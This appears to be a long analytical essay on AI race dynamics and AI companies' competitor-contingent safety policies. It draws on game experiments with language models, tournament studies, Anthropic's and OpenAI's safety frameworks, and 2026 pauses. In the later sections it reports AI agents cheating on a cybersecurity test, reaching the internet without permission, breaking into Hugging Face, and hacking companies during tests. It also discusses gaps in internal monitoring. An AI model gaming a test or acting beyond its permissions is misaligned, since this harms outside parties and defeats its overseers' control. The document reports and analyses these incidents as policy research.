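In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. It was 56% for people.

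GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its next choice. In a statistical model that predicted each choice from the state of the race, that move accounted for 7% of the predictive weight for GPT-5.4-nano and 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people but depended on the rival's last move about as much, at 51%. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the stated risk. It played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The researchers had expected this kind of response from people but did not find it.

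Each model's play was also more uniform than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of all races into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano used three in 95% of cases and Claude Opus 5 used only two. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human sample contained 340 individuals with different partners, while each model sample contained one model playing itself 30 times. But decisions could be just as uniform in a market where many companies delegated them to the same few models.

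The models' play depended heavily on their instructions, which said that the executive running the company had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although people's own attitudes to risk had made no measurable difference to how they played. This fits the crisis simulations in which AI players used nuclear weapons only after they were ordered to settle a dispute on their own terms. A company's instructions to its AI could matter more for safety than its choice of model.

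Only the two small OpenAI models played races with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model consistently played Unsafe more often as the number of companies rose. This was a poor test of whether more rivals lead to less care, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and number of companies had only ten races.

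In these larger races, GPT-5-nano without an assigned attitude did behave as the human study's title predicts. It played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With the two boldest attitudes, it played Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the boldest companies were leading because they had played Unsafe often. The same problem obscures the effect of position in the human data.

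It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. In a separate test that none of them took, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. When the researchers told the same game as different stories, the share of its moves that were Unsafe ranged from zero to about a third. The larger of the seven models may well have done better on this test. Even so, a sensible-looking choice of Safe or Unsafe does not show that a model weighed the risk.

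### Who takes risks in tournaments

Research on sport and laboratory contests shows in more detail how competitors who are behind take risks. In weightlifting, athletes must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can see how much risk each one intends to take. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Athletes announced heavier weights the further they were from first place, down to sixth. At sixth place the increase was 1.8 kg, half the usual rise from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank below sixth place and disappeared by about 17th.

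Athletes just behind the leaders can still win a medal with a bold lift, while those far behind gain little from trying. States that are behind act the same way in Stafford and colleagues' model. In a two-player race, neither player is out of contention unless the gap becomes very large, so the game with Safe and Unsafe moves could miss this pattern.

Risk-taking seems to depend on how close rivals are as well as on rank. In biathlon, athletes who ski fast just before shooting miss more targets. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) found in *Competition and Risk-Taking* that athletes skied that section faster when more competitors were near them and when the nearest ones were closer. The athletes' own attitudes to risk did not explain the result. But skiing in a group may also make athletes faster for physical reasons, such as shelter from the wind, so some of the extra speed may not reflect a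 choice to take more risk.

Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty because the researchers assign the competition. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared two-player contests with eight-player contests. In one version, performing better only raised a player's chance of winning a lottery, and in the other, the best performer always won. Players were especially inclined to take more risk in eight-player contests where the best performer always won. This supports Dafoe's view that pressure depends on how reliably extra effort leads to victory, as well as on the number of rivals.

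*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) reports a two-person experiment in which risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. If they do, a leader can protect its position by copying the follower's gamble; otherwise, it usually does better by playing safe. AI developers use similar methods, so a leading developer may have more reason to match a rival's risks than a leading weightlifter does.

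Some studies cast doubt on the idea that competition makes people take more risks. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* reports a natural experiment with professional teams, which found no evidence that those behind take more risk in the final stage. Embrey, Seel and Reiss, in *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024), found that laboratory players seemed to enjoy taking risks for their own sake, and that competing for a prize might weaken this enjoyment. If so, comparing competitors with people who have no rival could show a smaller effect of competition than theory predicts, or even the opposite effect.

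### Tabletop exercises

Small games leave out governments, spies and negotiations. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI that they ran from 2020 to 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, each team divides its research effort between projects and chooses political actions, some of them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

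When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety was important, but tended to put off their own safety work until the end. In almost every session, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though at least 39 of the sessions included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

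Some teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, but usually at least one of them secretly broke the agreement. In quite a few sessions the runner-up attacked the leader, for example with a cyberattack or military force, to stop it from deploying first. The game of Safe and Unsafe moves leaves out this danger to the leader. Sessions often went better when the teams paused before reaching the most advanced systems, and in almost every session at least one team championed safety.

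These sessions are useful examples of how a race might unfold, but weak evidence of how often it would. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper, and they had written records of only 17 sessions. They built the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. At the end of a game, a team that waits gives up its last chance to win, and a team that deploys a dangerous system faces no consequences after the session, whereas a real company would face them. As in the online experiment, every company in every session had rivals.

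### The experiment that would isolate competition

An experimenter could keep the online game and randomly assign some players to develop alone. Unsafe would still earn them 1.4 points more per round (2.2 instead of 0.8), and the setback rule would stay the same, but a coin toss would decide who got the 100 points. Speed would have no value beyond the extra points. In a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one Unsafe move would gain a solo player 1.4 points but lose them about 6.3 on average, so a solo player who wanted the most money should always play Safe. Any Unsafe play in this group would have a cause other than rivalry, such as enjoying risk or misunderstanding the game. The additional Unsafe play among people with rivals would be the effect of competition.

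Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, varied how competitive a task was while keeping the financial incentives equivalent, then measured how much risk people took afterwards. People were slightly more cautious after competition, but the difference was not significant. Experiments on the AI race need to make the same comparison, but measure risk-taking during the contest.

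A third group could race against the recorded moves of an earlier player. They would compete for the same prize but could not influence their rival. If they played Unsafe as often as people with a live opponent, the prize alone would explain the effect, and if they played it less often, the interaction between two people would explain the rest. The experimenter could also give randomly chosen players a head start of half a step, which would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the habits that make players fall behind.

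Half of each group should play a version in which a setback also takes money from someone outside the race. Comparing the halves would show whether people become more careful when others share the harm, and whether competition reduces that extra care.

Judging by how much players varied in the existing data, such a study would need only about 90 independent players per group to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two groups, and up to twice as many if players compete in pairs and influence each other. Researchers could run the same comparison with language models for much less money, provided the models first passed a test of whether they could follow the state of the race.

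## How rivals enter AI companies' safety policies and release decisions

The frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right, in writing, to promise less on safety if their competitors are careless. Such promises are voluntary and appear in safety policies, where a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will adopt if it finds them. Anthropic published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

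### From a promise to pause to an exception for rivals

In 2023 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. If a model was about to become more dangerous and the matching safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release.

Rivals could hardly affect this promise at first. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent, when AI could help to stop it.

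The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then also press the American government to regulate. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that many people took the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

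Anthropic made some changes to the policy without citing rivals. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the dangers of its current models did not justify that protection. The change would also have helped a company that wanted to release a model before it could meet the stricter requirement, so the motive is unclear from the timing.

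### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the language implying it would pause. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet, which means it changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, not because of anything a particular rival had done.

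Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, on models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. Protecting the most capable models against theft by well-resourced attackers such as states is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow it alone.

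Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change other than competition. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since a RAND report describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

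The last reason partly depends on rivalry, because a developer without rivals could wait until the security existed. It would lose revenue while it waited, but nobody would overtake it. The political reason also involves competition, because Anthropic says governments now prioritize competitiveness and growth. The difficulty of testing is the best evidence of a cause other than rivalry, since a monopolist would find it just as hard to tell how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

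### Promises that depend on how careful rivals are

Version 3.4 contains three competitor-contingent commitments:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, it will require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If all relevant competitors are careful**, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
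- **If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard**, it will make a significant effort to match it, provided this costs no more than it cost the competitor or a comparable amount. It does not promise to delay.

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the automation of AI research has probably helped to double the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing pace does not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research before either promise took effect.

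Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The promise to match careful rivals is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt. But it applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so one careless competitor, or missing evidence about one, releases Anthropic from it. If three companies made this promise and took good precautions but kept their methods secret, none could verify that the others were careful, so none would have to delay.

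Neither promise to delay covers a close race against careless rivals, where most models of AI races predict the greatest pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and since April the policy has stated that it remains free to do so, but it has not committed to pausing in those situations.

In a close race, Anthropic could justify going ahead by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already cause. If it does so while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain publicly how it compares with its competitors, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the decision.

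These requirements address a weakness in marginal reasoning. Suppose two companies' models would be equally useful to a terrorist. Withdrawing only one would not reduce the danger, because the terrorist could use the other. Each company could therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing both models would remove the danger. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, so readers should at least learn about the total risk, but nothing obliges the company to reduce it.

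### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ways. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

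If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

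Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions are in a separate part of the framework and may not apply here, so a rival's carelessness might influence this judgement without any public announcement.

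The clause drew criticism at once. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said the race to the bottom was "speeding up". In the clause, OpenAI announced when it might lower a safeguard and limited how far it could go, but adding the clause did not itself lower any safeguard.

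OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to rivals for changing its framework. In August 2026 it announced another revision after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Its upcoming model Astra also seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

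The table compares the two policies. Anthropic's promises in the last two rows apply only to highly capable models.

| Situation | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **No clear evidence about rivals** | Full safeguards | The safeguards it plans to achieve alone |
| **A rival has a dangerous model with weak safeguards** | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Keeps to its own plans, with no duty to meet the industry-wide standard |
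| **All relevant rivals are careful** | Full safeguards | Matches them, and delays if necessary |
| **A clear lead over all rivals** | Full safeguards | Shows that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delays if necessary |

OpenAI starts with a high safety standard and may lower it in response to rivals, while Anthropic starts with a lower standard that it may have to raise. This difference matters most when companies know little about each other, because each then keeps its original standard.

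### What happens when one company weakens a safeguard

Suppose companies A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's. Each has a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each uses a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests. A then loosens its filter to 90% because customers complain that it blocks harmless questions. A's clause does not allow this, because B has not loosened its own filter. The first cut must therefore have a cause other than the clause, such as a mistake or a broken promise.

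B now has to confirm that A's filter is weaker, for example by testing A's model. It must then judge whether loosening its own filter to 91% would meaningfully increase the overall risk. If the filters fail independently, an attacker who tries one dangerous request on both models had a 2% chance of getting help from at least one of them before A's change and has a 10.9% chance after it. The chance would rise to 18.1% if B followed A, so B should not loosen its filter.

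But the two filters may have the same weaknesses. If every request that gets past B's filter would also get past A's, the attacker's chance of success is 10% whether B's filter stops 99% or 91% of requests. B can then argue that its change adds no risk, announce the change and go ahead.

A cannot use B's change to justify going lower, because its clause requires it to stay more protective than B, and A is already less protective than B. The fall therefore stops with A at 90% and B just above it.

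A clause of this kind can let companies lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer's. The stopping point is therefore much lower if a third company, C, has no safety policy and a filter that stops only 50% of dangerous requests. A and B may then both go down to 51%, as long as they judge that this adds little to the overall risk.

The clause can also fail if companies overrate their own safeguards. Suppose A and B each overestimate the share of dangerous requests their own filter stops by two percentage points, but measure the other's correctly. B goes down to 89%, believing it is at 91% and still above A. A then goes down to 88%, believing it is at 90% and still above B. If each treats the other's filter as inadequate, after ten such moves the weaker filter stops only 80% of dangerous requests, although both companies believe they have kept to their policies.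 An outside evaluator could prevent this by measuring both filters in the same way.

If A and B had Anthropic's policy instead, neither could use the other's behaviour to justify going below the ASL-3 protections. But if A weakened its safeguards, B would not have to do more than its own plans required. Each company could also change its own minimum. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its board can approve another. A common rule would set a minimum that neither company could revise.

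### Was the promise to pause worth keeping?

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's new policy, which dropped a promise to pause. Without the promise, they think, the company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it by pausing would have been a credible sign of danger that might have moved others to act. A published report in which the company admits a high risk and still justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect.

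They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must get outside review only if its report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by the spring of 2026.

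Williams and Freund viewed the new policy more favorably after reading it more closely. Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have been very expensive. Its exception for rivals would have rewarded claims that the marginal risk was small. The new policy requires regular reports on the risks of all public models and the most dangerous internal ones. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep.

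Other critics accuse Anthropic of making its promise look firmer than it was, or of now playing down how firm it was. The 2024 exception weakens the charge of a broken promise, because the commitment had already been conditional for more than a year. Anthropic obscures this when it writes that the previous policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did. The exception does not fully rebut the criticism, however, because it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, whereas under the new policy Anthropic promises less for future models before any such rival has appeared.

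Anthropic's case against pausing alone holds only if rivals would keep going, the company needs to be at the frontier to do useful safety research, and whoever overtook it would be less careful. In Gan's model, rivals may either slow down or speed up when one company holds back, depending on what the losers keep. In Tan's model, two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, so the claim that the overtaking company would be less careful needs outside evidence.

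A short delay may hurt a company less than the argument suggests. When Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, its shares rose by about 7%, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause, or of whether rivals would use it to get ahead.

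Anthropic also argues that a company at the frontier can raise its rivals' standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes how hiring can work against it. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can raise safety even where customers do not reward it.

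The spread of safety policies gives this argument some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. But governments also wanted such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish them. Imitation can also spread exceptions. Anthropic widened its clause on rivals in October 2024 and OpenAI published its own six months later, which is consistent with imitation but does not prove it.

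Anthropic has kept some of its new, non-binding promises. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its own filters, almost three months before the target date. The aim was to match what the hundreds of outside testers in its reward scheme could find. So a public goal can produce safety work without the threat of a pause, though Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself.

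Amodei now asks for a law that would limit the pace of all frontier developers. His request fits the claim that rivalry weakened the promise to pause, though such a law could also benefit a market leader.

### Shorter tests

The reports of shortened tests at OpenAI are the most direct evidence that rivals have changed a company's conduct, because their anonymous sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the company revised its safety framework shortly after these reports.

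OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives another explanation for the company's automated tests. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built tests that could keep up. Experts still examine some models in more depth.

A company can spend less time testing each model without doing less testing overall. Suppose it used to release one model a year and test it for six months, and now releases six versions a year and tests each for one month. The total testing time is the same. This could work well if each version differs little from the last, because the testers can build on what they already know. However, they could miss a danger that takes more than a month to find.

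Both explanations can be true, because automation can make a shorter test possible and rivalry can lead the company to use all the time saved for an earlier release instead of more checks. The anonymous accounts are evidence that rivalry was at least part of the cause at OpenAI.

In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished one round three days late while improving its methods, and that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A company might also lengthen the interval to spend less on testing. A company could have either motive without facing any rivals, so this change is poor evidence for or against the effect of competition.

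### Missing and late safety reports

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. Other companies had published safety reports months after releasing their models, or not at all.

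Haste can explain a late safety report, since a company can release the model first and finish the report afterwards. It is harder for haste alone to explain why a report never appears, as with GPT-4.1, which could have gone on sale the same day with a report to follow. The company may have seen little benefit in writing one, and a monopolist could reach the same conclusion. It may also have wanted to keep details secret, because a detailed report may help competitors as well as the public. In that case rivalry would reduce transparency without making the tests worse.

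Comparing the dates of reports and model releases could help separate these causes. If haste explains the delays, reports should be latest for models released just after a rival's announcement, whereas the timing of rivals' releases should make no difference if companies merely see little benefit in reports. New laws may make such comparisons harder, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

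### The pace of new models

Rapid development can make testing less useful even if nobody shortens a test. Anthropic supported a long laboratory study of whether its models help people with dangerous biological work, and it reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. If a study takes six months and a new model appears every two months, the results describe a model three generations old, and the company has to guess how far they apply to its current one.

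Competition is one possible cause of the pace of releases, and technical progress is another. A monopolist whose research sped up would also have more models to release, but it would have less reason to release each improvement immediately, because its customers could not leave for a better product. Separating the two causes would require knowing how long companies hold finished models before release, and whether they hold them for less time when a rival is close.

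OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at times in 2026, OpenAI with its work on Astra in August and Anthropic with a delay in the autumn. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. In September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model rated Critical, which subjected it to stronger safeguards.

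The Astra case is evidence that a voluntary policy can restrain a company with close rivals. OpenAI set out in 2025 what it would do if a model reached the Critical level, and in 2026 it accepted a delay when it thought a model might have reached it. The case is weaker evidence about how much rivalry matters, because OpenAI might have waited longer or stopped earlier without competitors. OpenAI also had to answer for a recent break-in, which gave it a reason for caution that companies lack for most releases.

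### Internal models without full safeguards

Customers can complain when a product behaves badly, but they cannot see how a company protects the models it uses only internally. Even if customers reward well-behaved models, this therefore gives companies little incentive to improve internal safeguards.

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that the companies had not put internal safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the safety monitoring of the public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

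Developers have a good technical reason to switch off some safeguards when they test a model for dangerous abilities. A model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly, so its developer may underestimate what it can do. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses. But this does not explain the lack of monitoring, because developers can monitor a model without making it less capable.

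Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead attributed that gap to the company having underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and had not covered all training runs or all other uses of a model with access to tools.

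Monitoring can also slow development. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. If a project consists entirely of such work and its computing power is fixed, a five-month job would take six months. This is a real example of the trade-off between speed and safety that is simply an assumption in most models of an AI race. It gives a company in a close race a reason to leave some of the work unmonitored.

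The timing nevertheless supports Pachocki's explanation. OpenAI had close rivals before and after the break-in, but it accepted the burden of monitoring only afterwards, when its estimate of the danger had risen. Rivalry may still have contributed to the original gap, since a company in a hurry has less time to question a reassuring estimate, but neither Pachocki's account nor Chan's remarks establish that it did.

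There is even weaker evidence that competition led to a change in OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, the company may have made the change to save money or to spread the team's members across other projects. Linking the change to competition would require evidence of what the managers hoped to gain by it.

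## Attempts by AI companies and governments to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work and supported calls to slow the whole industry. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether AI rivals can slow down together. The results are hard to interpret, because a company that stops work after an accident may be doing so to repair the damage rather than for the common good.

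### A break-in and a petition

In June, before the accidents, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts this conditional offer with a 2023 open letter that asked every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

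In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how the agents were communicating. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

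A week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed at first, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

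The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, so signing did not oblige any company to do so. Whether such a statement can still change behaviour depends on which game describes the companies' situation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would sign and then carry on at full speed. In a stag hunt, each company would prefer to slow down if the others did, so learning that a rival's leaders also want to slow down is useful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the break-in that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

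### What OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this training was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, the model it suspected of being critically dangerous in cyberattacks. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

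Days before this announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were sound enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the paused training had resumed by then.

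Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety work by then.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
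|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| **OpenAI** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until at least 26 August |
| **OpenAI** | Development of Astra | Slower from 7 August; released on 3 September |
| **Anthropic** | Riskier training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| **Anthropic** | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks |
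| **Anthropic** | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Some people in the industry credited the summer pauses to the employees' statement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a success story for pacing. But OpenAI stopped some work a week before the statement appeared, immediately after discovering the break-in, and Anthropic's pauses also followed its own incidents, so the incidents explain the timing better than the statement does. Each company had found a fault in its own systems, which it would have wanted to repair even without competitors.

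The companies also did little to reassure each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps pacing only if it can soon see whether the other has stopped doing so. Anthropic waited until September to disclose pauses it had begun in the summer, so OpenAI could not have relied on them when it decided how long to wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions.

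Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint because no accident prompted it. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, including several of its most senior capability researchers. But Anthropic had its own reasons to wait. It plans to use part of the time to protect its next model against theft, since a stolen model would help competitors as well as criminals. The delay also strengthens Amodei's campaign for a law.

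### Whether the frontier slowed down

Both companies kept releasing products. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on the day it disclosed its pauses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after promising to slow the model's development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in the same period Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

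Google also kept releasing models. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's large recent improvement to AI helping to improve itself. The releases show that caution at two companies did not lead to a visible slowdown at a third. Google had probably begun work on the models before its rivals' pauses, so the releases don't prove that it took advantage of them.

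METR's measurements from November show no slowdown either. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it estimated that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Felstead had cited a doubling time of roughly four months in June.

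At the November rate, the length of tasks that AI models can do grows by about 9% in two weeks and 30% in six. A two-week pause at one company would be very hard to detect in such data, and Anthropic's longer delay began too late to affect the data. At the same rate, if the leading public model can do 27-hour tasks, as METR found on its newer tests, a company six weeks behind would have a model that can do tasks of about 21 hours.

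METR also examined OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), it calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. When progress is faster, a company that waits a month gives up more capability, and a company that doesn't wait has to fit more safety work into that month.

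Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

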